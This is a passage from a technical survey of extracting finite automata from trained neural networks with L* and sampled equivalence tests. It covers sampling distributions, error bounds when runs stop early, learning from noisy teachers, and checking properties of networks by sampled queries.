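where q·a is the state that symbol a leads to. To draw an accepted string of length n, the program begins in the start state. With i symbols still to write, it picks symbol a with probability c(q·a, i − 1)/c(q, i). Every accepted string of length n then has the same probability. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* uses a variant that weights the choices at each state equally before conditioning on the length, and computes all lengths up to 500 in one pass.

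This method only tests strings close to those already classified as accepted. If the network also accepts strings of a completely different form, small edits will not reach them.

### Walks from the states of the hypothesis

For each state of its hypothesis, L* keeps a string that leads there. A sampler can pick a state at random, start with its string and continue with random symbols. This helps when random strings rarely reach some of the states. Suppose L* has found a 20-bit password and built the 22-state DFA that accepts only this string, but the network also accepts every string that begins with the password followed by `0000`, a pattern that does not occur in the password. A random string of at least 24 bits begins this way about once in 17 million draws. The sampler picks the accepting state once in 22 draws. If the length of the continuation is chosen uniformly from 0 to 20, the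 continuation begins with `0000` about once in 20 draws, so at least one draw in 435 exposes the fault.

As with the hidden 20-bit prefix, the walk does not help L* find the password in the first place. *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito, 2026) used a simpler method, plain random walks with no choice of starting state, to answer L*'s equivalence queries. It tested this on controllers from SYNTCOMP, a benchmark collection for programs that build controllers from specifications. L* reproduced 77.3% of the benchmarks perfectly, judged by 1,000 traces of 20 steps from each learned machine. The targets were finite machines, not networks, so an exact automaton existed for each one.

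### One fault under different samplers

Suppose that a network over {0, 1} is meant to accept the strings that repeat `10` any number of times, but that it also accepts one superfluous 0 once `10` has appeared at least twice. It then wrongly accepts `10100` and `1010010`. L* can build the three-state DFA for the intended language from strings of at most three symbols, which do not reveal the fault. The disagreement set consists of the strings

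(10)^i 0 (10)^j, with i ≥ 2 and j ≥ 0.

It contains k − 1 strings of each odd length 2k + 1, starting with one string of length 5.

If all binary strings of up to 20 symbols are equally likely, the set contains 36 (1 + 2 + … + 8) of the 2,097,151 strings, so the error is 0.0017%.

If the sampler first draws a length between 0 and 20, the error is

(1/21) Σ_{k=2}^{9} (k − 1)/2^(2k+1) = 0.26%.

More than half of this comes from the single string `10100`, which the sampler draws once in 672 attempts.

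Now let the sampler write `10` between 0 and 10 times, each number being equally likely, and apply one random edit. The edit is an insertion, a replacement or a deletion with equal probability, at a random place and with a random symbol. Let m be the number of repetitions. Inserting a 0 always produces a string with one superfluous 0, and at 2(m − 1) of the 2m + 1 places, the result is in the disagreement set. Deleting a 1 has the same effect, because it leaves its 0 without a partner, and m − 2 of the 2m symbols are suitable. A replacement keeps the length even and never produces a string in the set. For m ≥ 2, the error is therefore

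(1/3) [ (m − 1)/(2m + 1) + (m − 2)/(2m) ].

For m = 5 this is 22%, and the average over all m from 0 to 10 is 17.6%.

The three-state DFA is the second hypothesis of the run, so at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 its test has 439 strings. The test finds the fault less than 1% of the time when the strings are drawn uniformly from all strings, 69% of the time when the length is drawn first, and practically always with the edited strings. Walks from the three states do no better than drawing the length first. A walk that starts with `1` is twice as likely to end in the disagreement set, but one that starts with `0` cannot end there, so the average chance is still 0.26%.

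Edited strings miss other faults. Suppose the network accepts every string that begins with `0000` and is correct on all others. The same samplers then give very different values.

| Sampler | Error if the network accepts a superfluous 0 | Error if it accepts everything that begins with `0000` |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over all strings of up to 20 symbols | 0.0017% | 6.3% |
| Length first, then a uniform string | 0.26% | 5.1% |
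| One edit to an accepted string | 17.6% | 0 |
| Walk from a random state | 0.26% | 5.3% |
| Half length first, half one edit | 8.9% | 2.5% |

### Mixtures of distributions

The last sampler in the table tosses a fair coin for each string to decide which of two methods to use. It is the only one whose error exceeds 1% for both faults, and it is a single distribution like any other, so the PAC guarantee applies to it unchanged. The guarantee also carries over to each component. Suppose that D draws from D₁ with probability β and from D₂ otherwise, and let S be the disagreement set. Then

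D(S) = β D₁(S) + (1 − β) D₂(S) ≥ β D₁(S),

so if the error under D is at most ε, the error under D₁ is at most ε/β. This is the transfer bound with c = 1/β, and here the constant is known in advance because the user has chosen β. With the fair coin and ε = 0.01, the error is at most 2% under each component. A user who wants 1% for both can set ε to 0.005, which doubles the number of strings. Ten equally weighted components would need ten times as many.

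The component errors cannot all reach these limits at once, because their weighted average is at most ε. If the error under D₁ is 2%, the error under D₂ must be zero.

The program can take exactly half of its r strings from each component instead of tossing a coin for each one. A bad hypothesis then passes with probability (1 − p₁)^(r/2) (1 − p₂)^(r/2), where p₁ and p₂ are its errors under the two components. This is at most the coin version's (1 − (p₁ + p₂)/2)^r, because a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean.

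### Samplers that adapt to the hypothesis

If the test strings come from walks from the hypothesis's states or edits to strings it accepts, D changes with every hypothesis. The bound for a single test still holds, but it limits only the error under that hypothesis's D. Two accepted automata from different runs would each have an error of at most 1% under a different distribution, so a user could not compare them. A walk from a two-state hypothesis also covers less than one from a 50-state hypothesis.

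Some searches adapt even within a test, for example by editing strings that came close to changing the network's label. The draws are then not independent, so the sample-size formula no longer follows.

A mixture solves both problems. Each string comes from a fixed distribution D₁ with a constant probability β, and otherwise from any adaptive method. If the hypothesis has an error of p under D₁, each string is a counterexample with probability at least βp, even given all the earlier results. The probability that all r strings miss the error is therefore at most (1 − βp)^r. With β = ½, the program needs twice the usual number of strings to guarantee an error of at most ε under D₁, but about half of them can come from whatever search finds counterexamples fastest. These adaptive strings don't strengthen the guarantee, but they are useful because L* often needs many counterexamples before its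 hypothesis is accurate enough to pass a test.

### Oracles that also give probabilities

When the sampling distribution is a language model, the learner can get more from it than random strings. Marzouk analyses extraction with a reference model that both supplies the strings and serves as the standard for judging the automaton, and defines four ways to query it. In the table, s is the alphabet size, and the complexities omit constant factors.

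| Oracle | What it returns | Queries needed for an error of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A random string | (s ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε³ |
| Probability weight | A random string and its probability | Marzouk defines it but gives no analysis |
| Most probable string | The most probable string that the learner has not yet seen | s^((1/c) ln(1/ε)) |
| Test | Yes, if the automaton's error is within ε of the best that any DFA can reach | Not applicable |

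The test oracle is meant to allow for networks whose language is not regular. But Wu also proves that DFAs can approximate any language with arbitrarily small error under any distribution. The oracle then has to decide whether the error is at most ε, which a sampled equivalence test does approximately.

The bound for the sampling oracle applies to a learner that only receives random strings with the network's labels and returns the DFA with the best trade-off between errors on the sample and number of states. Estimating the error of every n-state DFA to within ε takes a number of strings proportional to n/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Marzouk assumes that the smallest sufficiently accurate DFA has at most about 1/ε states, so the number of strings grows as 1/ε³, again up to logarithmic factors. Reducing ε tenfold then takes more than 1,000 times as many strings, compared with ten times as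 many for a sampled test of a given hypothesis. The bound doesn't include the time needed to find the best DFA, which is the hard part when the learner can't choose its membership queries.

Testing the most probable strings gives a guarantee without δ. If the learner has correct labels for strings whose total probability is at least 1 − ε, any DFA that fits them is certain to have an error of at most ε. The bound in the table holds when the probability of drawing a string of at least t symbols is at most e^(−ct). Marzouk describes the number of strings needed as linear in 1/ε for small alphabets, but this depends on c. With the stopping rule at μ = 0.1, c is 0.105, so for two symbols and ε = 0.01 the learner needs all strings of up to 43 symbols, about 18 trillion. Marzouk notes that the bound is for the worst case, in which all strings of the same length are equally likely, and that it would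 be catastrophic for the large vocabularies of natural language.

The oracle that returns a probability with each string also allows a bound that holds with certainty. The learner adds up the probabilities of the distinct strings on which the hypothesis and the network agree, and the error is at most 1 minus this sum. If 1,000 commands make up 99.5% of a system's traffic, agreement on all of them limits the error to 0.5%. Under the stopping rule with two symbols, agreement on all 1,023 strings of up to nine symbols only limits the error to 35%, whereas agreement on 1,023 random strings in a single test limits it to 0.3% with δ = 0.05. Known probabilities are therefore most useful when a few strings account for most of the traffic.

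### Sampling trees for nested languages

Bracket languages and programming languages have a nested structure that no DFA can follow to unlimited depth. An earlier method by Barbot and others extracts grammars for such languages by learning an automaton that reads trees, and answers equivalence queries by searching the hidden states of a recurrent network. Da Silva and Yovine replace that search with a sampled test on trees. The test needs only the network's labels, so it also works for transformers.

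In the encoding, an opening bracket becomes a node with two branches. The left branch holds what is inside the pair, and the right branch begins with the matching closing bracket. A closing bracket has one branch, which holds what follows it, and an empty leaf ends each branch. Reading the nodes from the top, left branch first, recovers the string. Every balanced string has exactly one tree that follows this pattern, so a sampler could draw balanced strings and convert them. This is enough for the old version of the learner, which treats every ill-formed string as rejected.

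The new version, which uses the network's real answers, has to sample trees directly because a string doesn't always have one proper tree. For example, no tree that follows the pattern gives the string `(()`, but five other trees do when read back. The learner stores each of these as a separate row, and nothing marks one of them as the proper tree. Balanced strings also have duplicates. Nine trees give `(())`, but only one has the correct shape. The learner records a rejection for the other eight without running the network, since the correct tree already holds the answer.

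Da Silva and Yovine tested both versions on 18 targets. Fifteen were programs for properly nested languages, tested with ε and δ at 0.005. On these, the two versions produced identical automata with one to four states, and none of the 24,228 ill-formed trees tried led to an accepted string. Another program accepted balanced strings with or without one extra `)` at the front. The old version learned 2 states and found 134 accepted ill-formed strings in 708 attempts, while the new one learned 12 states and found 1,777 in 8,576. All these strings had surplus closing brackets, which points to the planted fault. For a program that accepted every string, the old version learned 2 states and the new one learned 21. The last target was the transformer trained on balanced brackets, from which the old version learned 2 states using 136 membership queries and the new one learned 53 states using 13,594.

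The number of states depends partly on the encoding. A DFA that accepts every string needs only one state, but the tree version has to reject wrongly shaped trees of balanced strings and accept the trees of ill-formed ones. When a tree has a single chain of n opening brackets followed by m closing ones, the automaton must check whether n equals m, which no finite automaton can do for all n and m. An exact equivalence query would therefore never stop returning counterexamples, and the automaton has 21 states because that is where the sampled test happened to stop. The same limitation could affect the transformer's 53-state automaton.

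Da Silva and Yovine assume that the sampler draws trees uniformly, which requires a size limit, as it does for strings. For the transformer, they used a maximum depth of 5. With one kind of bracket, there are about 1.13 billion trees of up to this depth, counting a lone leaf as depth 0, and only 22 of them encode balanced strings. If all these trees were equally likely, a sample would practically never contain a balanced string. A program that builds trees from the top down, choosing among `(`, `)` and an empty leaf with equal probability, produces a correctly shaped tree 35% of the time, but that tree nearly always encodes the empty string. Only 1.3% of the trees it builds encode balanced strings with at least one bracket.

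At the 5% tolerance used for the transformer, the guarantee under either distribution would allow an automaton that is wrong on every non-empty balanced string. The membership queries make this unlikely, and the grammars from the two versions agreed on the sampled trees, though da Silva and Yovine leave open whether they agree in general. If half of the draws were balanced strings of varied length, converted into trees, the guarantee at the same tolerance would limit the error on those strings to at most 10%.

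### Transformers and language models

One of the two transformers in TAYSIR was a single-block classifier trained on a 64-symbol language from MLRegTest. Muškardin and colleagues found that it behaved like a two-state DFA. Their method treated the network as a black box and tested hypotheses with conformance testing and the validation strings.

The other was a language model with eight blocks, trained on text over 33 symbols. Because it returns a number between 0 and 1 rather than a label, Muškardin and colleagues sorted its outputs for the validation strings and divided them into 20 groups. They then extracted a Moore machine, an automaton in which each state has an output, here one of the 20 groups. After 200 rounds of learning, the machine had 1,412 states and a mean squared error of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. This corresponds to a typical error of about 0.00035, which is small compared with the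 probability of a likely string but could exceed that of a rare one.

Equivalence tests for transformers can also be done without sampling. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) builds on the method of Weiss and colleagues, which needs access to the network's internal states. The sampled test needs only the model's answers.

For full-sized language models, the size of the vocabulary is a greater obstacle than the size of the sample. The number of strings in a sampled test does not depend on the alphabet, but L* needs a table entry for every state and symbol. With ten states and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the upper bound of m²(1 + |Σ|) membership queries is about 5 million, while all ten equivalence tests together need at most 6,813 random strings at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The transformers in these experiments had alphabets of 2 to 64 symbols.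 Extracting an automaton from a larger model would require restricting the inputs to a small set of tokens or grouping tokens that the model treats alike, and the guarantee would then hold only for strings over that reduced alphabet.

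## The guarantee when the learner is stopped early

Angluin's guarantee covers only runs that end with a passed test. If the network's language is not regular, every DFA has a counterexample, and L* may keep adding states until the user runs out of time. Even if the language is regular, its smallest DFA may be too large to learn in the available time. The user is then left with an automaton that failed its most recent test. The number of test strings on which the automaton and the network disagreed still gives some information about the automaton's error.

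### Two limits on L*

Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, added two limits to L* so that every run ends. Their algorithm, Bounded-L*, takes a maximum number of states and a maximum length for membership queries, in addition to the usual ε and δ. Mayr analysed the algorithm in more detail in his 2019 thesis.

1. Fill the observation table until it is closed and consistent. If this requires a membership query longer than the maximum, stop and return the previous hypothesis.
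2. Build a hypothesis and test it on fresh random strings, using Angluin's sample size.
3. If it passes, return it.
4. If it fails and has more states than the maximum, return it anyway.
5. Otherwise, add the counterexample to the table and go back to step 1.

The program checks the state limit only after each test, so if no test succeeds, a limit of ten states always produces an automaton with at least eleven. One counterexample can add several states, and in one of Mayr's experiments with this limit, the returned automata had 11 to 13 states.

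The effect of the length limit is harder to predict. Bounded-L* uses Angluin's original procedure, which adds the counterexample to the table as a row and then extends it by one symbol. A counterexample with 12 symbols therefore requires queries with 13. If the maximum query length is 12, that counterexample ends the run, however few states the hypothesis has. Shorter counterexamples can also end the run once the table has columns with long labels.

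In both cases, Bounded-L* returns the last automaton that L* proposed. The user knows some of the strings on which this automaton is wrong, but the PAC guarantee does not apply to it.

### Bounding the error after a failed test

Suppose that the last test drew r strings and that the network and the automaton disagreed on k of them. They agreed on the other r − k. There are C(r, k) ways to choose which r − k strings these are, and if the automaton has an error of p, the strings in any one such choice all agree with probability (1 − p)^(r−k). The probability of a result this good is therefore at most the sum over all choices:

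Pr[at most k disagreements] ≤ C(r, k)(1 − p)^(r−k) ≤ C(r, k) e^(−p(r−k)).

Setting the last expression equal to δ and solving for p gives

ε* = (ln C(r, k) + ln(1/δ)) / (r − k).

If the automaton's error were larger than ε*, the probability of seeing k or fewer disagreements in the test would have been below δ. For k = 0, the formula reduces to ln(1/δ)/r, the bound for a passed test. Mayr derives ε* from the probability of exactly k disagreements and leaves out the factor p^k, the probability that k particular strings all disagree.

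With ε = δ = 0.05, the tenth test of a run has 199 strings. If three of them are counterexamples, C(199, 3) is 1,293,699 and ε* is 8.7%. This bound is valid but loose, because for an error of 4% the omitted factor p³ is about one in 16,000. A computer can instead solve the exact equation

Σ_{j=0}^{3} C(199, j) p^j (1 − p)^(199−j) = 0.05,

which gives p = 3.85%. This is less than half of ε* and also below the tolerance of 5%, so by the exact calculation, this one test is good evidence that the rejected automaton was accurate enough.

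Mayr also keeps ε fixed and calculates how much confidence the failed test provides, using δ* = C(r, k) e^(−ε(r−k)). Mayr acknowledges that δ* can exceed 1, and in the example it is 72. The exact probability that an automaton with an error of 5% produces at most three disagreements is 0.9%.

The same looseness affects a third calculation in the thesis, the sample size needed for a test that allows k disagreements. For three disagreements at ε = δ = 0.05, Mayr's formula requires 384 strings, while the exact calculation requires 153. Mayr decided against such a tolerant test because solving his equation takes a lot of computation and passing the test gives no stronger guarantee than passing the usual one. But a tolerant test, like the one used by Hong and colleagues, can accept a compact automaton that would almost never pass the usual test.

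All these bounds depend on the value of k, so the program has to finish the sample even after it finds a counterexample, and a failed test takes as much computation as a passed one.

### Which tests have to share δ

The 3.85% bound is calculated by giving the whole failure probability δ to one test, the same shortcut as in the later formula by Mayr and colleagues for passed tests. For example, the third test at ε = δ = 0.01 has 669 strings, and if it finds no disagreement, ε* is 0.69%. With Angluin's shares, the third test gets only δ/8, and the bound rises to 1.00%, the ε the user asked for. For the failed tenth test above, the share δ/2^10 raises the exact bound from 3.85% to 8.1%.

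That correction is larger than necessary for a run that reaches the limit on states. The program can count the states of a hypothesis before it draws the test strings, and so determine whether the test will be the last one. It can reserve half of δ for the last test and divide the other half among the earlier ones. The exact bound is then 4.3%.

The length limit does not allow this, because the run stops only if the counterexample is too long, which depends on the strings the test has drawn. A sample that happens to contain few counterexamples is more likely to contain only long ones, so runs tend to stop after tests that made the automaton look better than it is. Any test could be the last, so all of them must share δ. If there is also a limit of ten states, there are at most eleven tests, since every failed test adds at least one state. Equal shares of δ/11 then give a bound of 5.5%.

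| Share of δ = 0.05 given to the tenth test | Exact bound | ε* |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 3.85% | 8.7% |
| Half, reserved for the test at the state limit | 4.3% | 9.1% |
| 1/11, equal shares over at most eleven tests | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 1/1,024, Angluin's shares | 8.1% | 12.2% |

A simpler solution, which also works when choosing among several runs, is to test the returned automaton once more on fresh strings. This test can use all of δ. If 15 of 1,000 fresh strings are counterexamples, the exact upper bound on the error is 2.3%.

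### Whether a close enough DFA exists

This analysis would still be needed with looser limits, because there may be no DFA with error below ε that is small enough for L* to find. Mayr gives a different reason, that the network's language may not be regular, so no DFA is guaranteed to satisfy the PAC condition, whatever ε and δ are. This is incorrect. Under any distribution, strings beyond some length have total probability below ε, so a DFA that stores the network's labels for all strings up to that length has error below ε.

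If the sampler draws only strings of at most m symbols, the version of L* that adds a suffix of each counterexample as a new column must end for any language, so even a large DFA is within reach in principle. The suffix begins after the point where the hypothesis went wrong, so it has at most m − 1 symbols. It can't already be a column, because it gives different results for two strings that the hypothesis assigned to the same state, and such strings agree on every existing column. Every failed test therefore adds a new column from the finitely many strings with 1 to m − 1 symbols. Between tests, L* only adds rows until the table is closed, which must happen because a table with c columns has at most 2^c different rows.

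Angluin's original procedure, which Bounded-L* uses, also terminates. It adds each counterexample to the table as a row, and every later hypothesis classifies that string correctly, so no string can be a counterexample twice.

For two symbols and a maximum length of ten, the first argument gives a limit of 1,022 failed tests. For the 28 symbols of the parentheses example, the limit is about 11 trillion. Many languages lead to far fewer failed tests. If a network has learned balanced parentheses perfectly and no test string has more than ten symbols, the suffix version of L* ends with at most eleven states, because suffixes of up to nine symbols can tell apart only the depths from 0 to 9, and all other strings share one more state. For palindromes of length 20, where the DFA needs at least 1,024 states, the tests alone could take up to 37 million strings at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 if L* added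 one state at a time.

The argument does not extend to samplers without a maximum length, such as the stopping rule, which can always produce a longer suffix. It also does not imply that L* finds the smallest DFA that is close enough. Membership queries join rows and columns into strings longer than any test string, and L* separates two states as soon as one such query distinguishes them, even if the difference hardly affects the error.

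So Mayr's conclusion is right for a run with limits, but the reason is computational. The limits can end the run long before L* reaches a hypothesis that would pass the equivalence test.

### Different automata from the same network

The smallest DFA for a regular language is unique, so runs of L* that end with an exact answer all return the same automaton, whichever counterexamples they used. In his easiest experiment, Mayr trained an LSTM on the strings over {a, b} that are empty or end in a, and the network made no errors on the test sets. All 100 runs, with various values of ε and δ, returned the correct automaton.

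In two other experiments, Mayr trained LSTMs on strings labelled by a more complicated DFA. They learned it poorly, misclassifying 43% and 33% of their test strings, so he used extraction to find out what they had learned instead. He ran Bounded-L* 20 times on each network with ε = δ = 0.05, and every run reached its limit.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 10 states | Queries of 12 symbols |
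| Different automata in 20 runs | 6 | 11 |
| Number of states | 11 to 13 | 4 to 27 |
| Measured error compared with ε | Below for all automata | Above for all automata |
| Measured error compared with ε* | Below for all automata | Below or equal for all automata |

The automata from the first network all failed their tests, although their measured errors were below the tolerance. This is unsurprising, because an automaton with an error of 3% passes a test of 199 strings only about once in 430 attempts.

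The measured errors never exceeded ε*, which is consistent with the theory but is a weak test of it, because ε* is often more than twice the exact bound. For a small automaton, ε* is also necessarily large. L* proposes a four-state hypothesis no later than fourth, and the fourth test has 116 strings, so even one disagreement gives an ε* of 6.7%.

Mayr attributes the variation to three causes: the network's language may not be regular, the test strings are random, and the program has to choose among the counterexamples it finds. He always used the shortest one. Zuluaga and Chacón tried other criteria and found none that worked better.

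Results can still vary between runs even when runs can pass their tests. Mayr trained an LSTM on the alternating bit protocol, a simple scheme for sending messages over an unreliable connection, and limited queries to five symbols. Some runs returned a two-state automaton and others a four-state one. All the two-state runs had reached the limit, while almost all the four-state runs had passed.

This matters to anyone who reads the automaton as an explanation of the network. Different automata produced by L* always accept different languages, so at most one of the eleven automata from the second network can match that network exactly. A reader who saw only one of them could not tell whether a given state or loop came from the network or from the strings the test happened to draw. The PAC guarantee limits this variation only loosely, since two automata that each disagree with the network on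 at most 5% of strings can disagree with each other on up to 10%.

If further runs of L* produce different automata, the differences can also help test the first one. A parallel walk through two automata gives the shortest string that only one of them accepts. The network must agree with one of the two, so this string is a counterexample to the other. One run of the network shows which automaton misclassifies it, and the string may be one that the sampler would almost never have drawn.

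Agreement between runs is weaker evidence. In Mayr's last experiment, an LSTM learned which sequences of actions are possible on a shopping website, and it misclassified about one of 16,000 test sequences. Bounded-L* returned six different automata with 3 to 13 states. Mayr then tried a sequence in which a customer adds a product to the cart, empties the cart and buys its contents. The network accepted this sequence, but the automaton he was examining rejected it, as did most of the others. Someone who trusted most of the automata would have concluded that the network had learned that nobody can buy from an empty cart. A membership query for that sequence was more reliable than any of the automata.

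### Learning from a noisy DFA

Nobody knows what an ideal extraction from a trained network would return. Ye and colleagues did not have this problem when they ran L* on corrupted DFAs, because they knew the original DFAs.

They generated random DFAs with 20 to 60 states and used the stopping rule with μ = 0.01, which gives strings of 99 symbols on average. Repeating a query always gave the same label, even when the label was wrong. They ran a more efficient variant of L* with ε = δ = 0.005. They stopped it after 250 rounds because the distance to the original DFA had mostly settled by then in preliminary runs, apart from a few peaks.

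This limit stopped nearly every run because the later tests use so many strings. A correct hypothesis with 40 states would come up at about the 40th test, which has 6,605 strings. If the device inverts 0.1% of the labels, that hypothesis has only a 0.13% chance of passing.

The next table gives the average results when the device inverted a fixed share of labels at random. The gain is the distance between the original DFA and the noisy device, divided by the distance between the original DFA and the learned DFA. A gain above 1 means learning removed some of the noise.

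| Inverted labels | Distance of learned DFA from original | Distance of learned DFA from noisy device | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 13.3% | 0.07 |
| 0.5% | 4.4% | 4.8% | 0.11 |
| 0.25% | 0.33% | 0.57% | 0.75 |
| 0.15% | 0.027% | 0.17% | 5.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.006% | 0.10% | 15.8 |

With few labels inverted, the learned DFA was much closer to the original than the device that answered the queries was. With 1% inverted, it was more than ten times further from the original than the device was, so the learner had amplified the noise. Ye and colleagues put the threshold for amplification near 0.25%. A probable reason is that a wrong label can send a transition to the wrong state, and a string of 99 symbols passes through many transitions. Randomly replacing input symbols instead of inverting labels produced a similar threshold, between 0.1% and 0.5%.

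These results show that an automaton from a stopped run can be excellent or useless depending on the network's errors, but they are not PAC guarantees. When a run reaches its limit, the user can't tell which case applies without measuring the automaton's error against the network.

Ye and colleagues used a counting rule to produce the systematic errors. They gave each symbol a score and made the device accept every string whose total score was zero or less, in addition to the DFA's language. The gain was between 0.48 and 0.72 whether there were many errors or few. When the device differed from the original on about 0.14% of strings, the learned DFA differed on average by 0.21% from the original and by 0.12% from the device. L* had learned part of the counting rule. Ye and colleagues leave open how L* handles the errors of recurrent networks.

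The gain also depended on string length. With 0.1% of the labels inverted, it was 2.3 for strings averaging 9 symbols, 8.9 for 99 and 10.9 for 199, but only 1.8 for 999. Ye and colleagues suggest that short strings do not distinguish the languages well enough and that very long ones make the learner fit the noise.

Because L* kept adding states until the limit, the learned DFAs were on average about twice as large as the originals. To reduce them, Ye and colleagues saved the hypothesis every ten rounds. After the run, they compared each saved automaton with the last one, from smallest to largest, and returned the first that was almost equivalent to it. With 0.15% of the labels inverted, this reduced the average size from 77 states to 49, and the gain fell only from 3.4 to 3.3. With 1% inverted, the average size stayed at about 182 states. The same method could make automata from Bounded-L*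 easier to read, if the program tests the selected automaton on fresh strings.

### Teachers that make permanent mistakes

Ye and colleagues did not study devices that give different answers to the same query, a problem that *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (2023) addresses. The paper covers both cases where the system processes a different input from the one the learner sent and cases where the learner receives a wrong output. Its method does not assume a particular kind of noise and is designed to save queries by taking conflicts into account.

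Later work returned to permanent errors because large language models make them. Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2024), in *LLMs as Probabilistic Minimally Adequate Teachers for DFA Learning*, use a language model to answer membership queries and assume that some answers are wrong and stay wrong when the learner asks again. Their follow-up, *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query* (2026), presents CAPAL, an algorithm for a teacher that may invert labels but always gives valid counterexamples.

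CAPAL assumes that counterexamples are valid even though a noisy model answers the membership queries. When extracting from a network, by contrast, membership answers are correct by definition, since the network's answers define the language, and the equivalence test is unreliable. CAPAL's counterexamples have to come from a source other than the noisy model, because some would be false if that model also labeled the strings for a sampled test.

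*CEDAR* (2026) obtains counterexamples by acting in an environment. It uses CAPAL to learn a DFA that describes how an agent can complete a natural-language instruction, and a language model answers the membership queries. To test a hypothesis, the system follows a shortest path through the DFA to an accepting state and carries out the corresponding actions. If the DFA accepts but the agent has not reached its goal, the sequence is a counterexample. If a transition fails in practice, the system disables it and looks for another path. If no path remains, it records the failed sequence as a negative counterexample.

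Learning ends when an execution succeeds without producing a counterexample within the interaction budget. This is enough for an agent that needs one working plan, but it does not bound the DFA's error under any wider distribution, because a successful execution checks only one accepted sequence. The DFA could still wrongly accept many longer sequences.

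## Checking a property of a network by sampled queries

Often a user needs to answer only one question about a network and doesn't need an automaton for its whole language. The operator of the shopping website in Mayr's experiment, for example, might only want to know whether the network ever accepts a purchase from an empty cart. A rule against such purchases defines a set P of permitted strings, and the network obeys the rule if every string it accepts is in P. If N is the network's language, the set of violations is N \ P, the strings in N that are not in P. A rule that the network must accept certain strings works the same way with accepting and rejecting swapped.

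Two methods use sampled queries to look for violations, which are strings that the network N accepts but the property P does not allow. Extract-then-check learns an automaton for N and compares it with P. On-the-fly checking uses L* to learn the set of violations, N \ P. When they find no violation, both methods give the same guarantee, but only on-the-fly checking always has a real violating string when it reports a violation.

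### Extract-then-check

The program runs L* with sampled tests until a hypothesis A passes, and then compares A with P. If P is regular, the program can do this comparison exactly by walking through A and an automaton for P in parallel, without running the network.

Suppose that A accepts only permitted strings. If the network accepts a forbidden string, A rejects that string, so it lies in the disagreement set. Therefore

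D(N \ P) ≤ D(N \ A) ≤ error of A under D.

The probability that the method passes a network whose violations have a total probability above ε is at most δ.

Now suppose that A accepts a forbidden string w. The network may reject w, in which case the mistake belongs to the automaton alone. One run of the network on w settles this for w but not for the other forbidden strings that A accepts. If these are common, the PAC guarantee helps, because A and the network differ only on strings with total probability at most ε:

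D(N \ P) ≥ D(A \ P) − ε.

If ε is 1% and the forbidden strings that A accepts have a probability of 3%, the network breaks the rule on at least 2% of strings, unless A's error exceeds ε, which happens with probability at most δ. If their probability is below 1%, the network may not break the rule at all, so a verdict that it does can be false. ε bounds the probability of the strings on which A is wrong, although Mayr and colleagues write that it bounds the probability of a wrong verdict, whatever the verdict.

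### Learning the violations directly

On-the-fly checking, which Mayr and colleagues proposed in 2020, learns an automaton for the strings that the network N accepts and the rule forbids, without building one for N itself. It answers each membership query by running N on the string and evaluating the rule, and the sampled test compares the hypothesis with answers computed the same way. The rule can be anything a program can evaluate on a given string, including a non-regular language or a second network.

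A run can end in three ways, and two of them yield a real violation.

If the returned automaton accepts some string, it has a reachable accepting state. L* stores a string u that leads to this state, and it marked the state accepting because the membership query for u returned yes. The network therefore accepts u, which the rule forbids.

If the returned automaton accepts no strings but failed its last test, the run reached a limit like those of Bounded-L*. Since the automaton rejects every string, the counterexample from that test must be in N \ P.

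If the automaton accepts nothing and passed its test, the run has found no violating string. None of the r test strings was in N \ P, which happens with probability at most e^(−εr) if violations have probability above ε under D. The conclusion depends on ε, δ and D only in this case.

Every 1 in the observation table marks a real violation, so a program that only checks whether the property holds can stop at the first one. If it continues, it produces an automaton that approximately describes the violations. This automaton may accept strings that are not violations, so the user should run the network on any string taken from it.

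A run that finds no violation ends at its first test, because a second test takes place only if the first finds one. An empty result therefore doesn't require dividing δ over several tests, and (1/ε) ln(1/δ) strings are enough, or 461 for ε = δ = 0.01. Before the first test, L* has queried only the empty string and the single symbols, so an empty result amounts to testing the rule on random strings, and L* helps only after a violation has turned up.

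Mayr and colleagues used slightly larger samples. Their empty results at ε = δ = 0.01 come from 600 or 669 strings, the sizes that Angluin's formula gives for a second and a third test. The schedule printed in the 2020 paper would give other sizes. *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Yovine and Visca, 2021) uses Angluin's formula instead.

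### The case studies

The two papers report largely the same experiments, usually with five runs per setting. The table gives the main rule for each network.

| Network | Accuracy | Rule | Result of on-the-fly checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parentheses, 3 symbols | 100% on 50,000 strings | Accept only strings of the language | No violation in samples of 1,476 to 239,659 strings |
| Two kinds of bracket, 5 symbols | 99.646% on 50,000 strings | Accept only strings of the language | Violations in some runs |
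| Shopping website | 100% on 16,000 strings | No purchase from an empty cart | Violations |
| Cruise controller | 99.91% on 16,000 strings | No braking without earlier acceleration | No violation in samples of 669 to 66,847 strings |
| File system logs | 98.35% on 33,600 logs | Accept no log with a symbol seen only in abnormal logs | Violations in all runs |
| DNA sequences | 100% on the training data, no test set | Accept only sequences with a TATA-box | No violation in samples of 600 to 105,967 strings |

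For the parentheses network, a check at ε = δ = 0.005 took 6 milliseconds on average, compared with 3 seconds for extracting an automaton. As a control, Mayr and colleagues also tried two rules that a correct network must break, such as one that permits only strings of the letter c, and every run found violations. Extracting an automaton first and then checking it would require deciding whether a context-free language contains a given regular one. No algorithm can do this for all context-free languages, but one exists for those that a deterministic machine with a stack can recognise, including the languages here.

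The 50,000 correctly classified strings were already stronger evidence than the smallest of these checks, provided they were not used in training. At δ = 0.005, they bound the error under their own distribution at 0.011%, while the 1,476 strings in the smallest check bound the violation rate at 0.36%.

The network for two kinds of bracket broke its rule. The published running times at ε = δ = 0.005 imply that four of the five runs ended within milliseconds, too short for anything but an empty result. The fifth ran for two minutes and found a violation. The four empty results are consistent with the guarantee if violations are rarer than one string in 200, but a user who ran the check once would probably have concluded that the network obeyed the rule.

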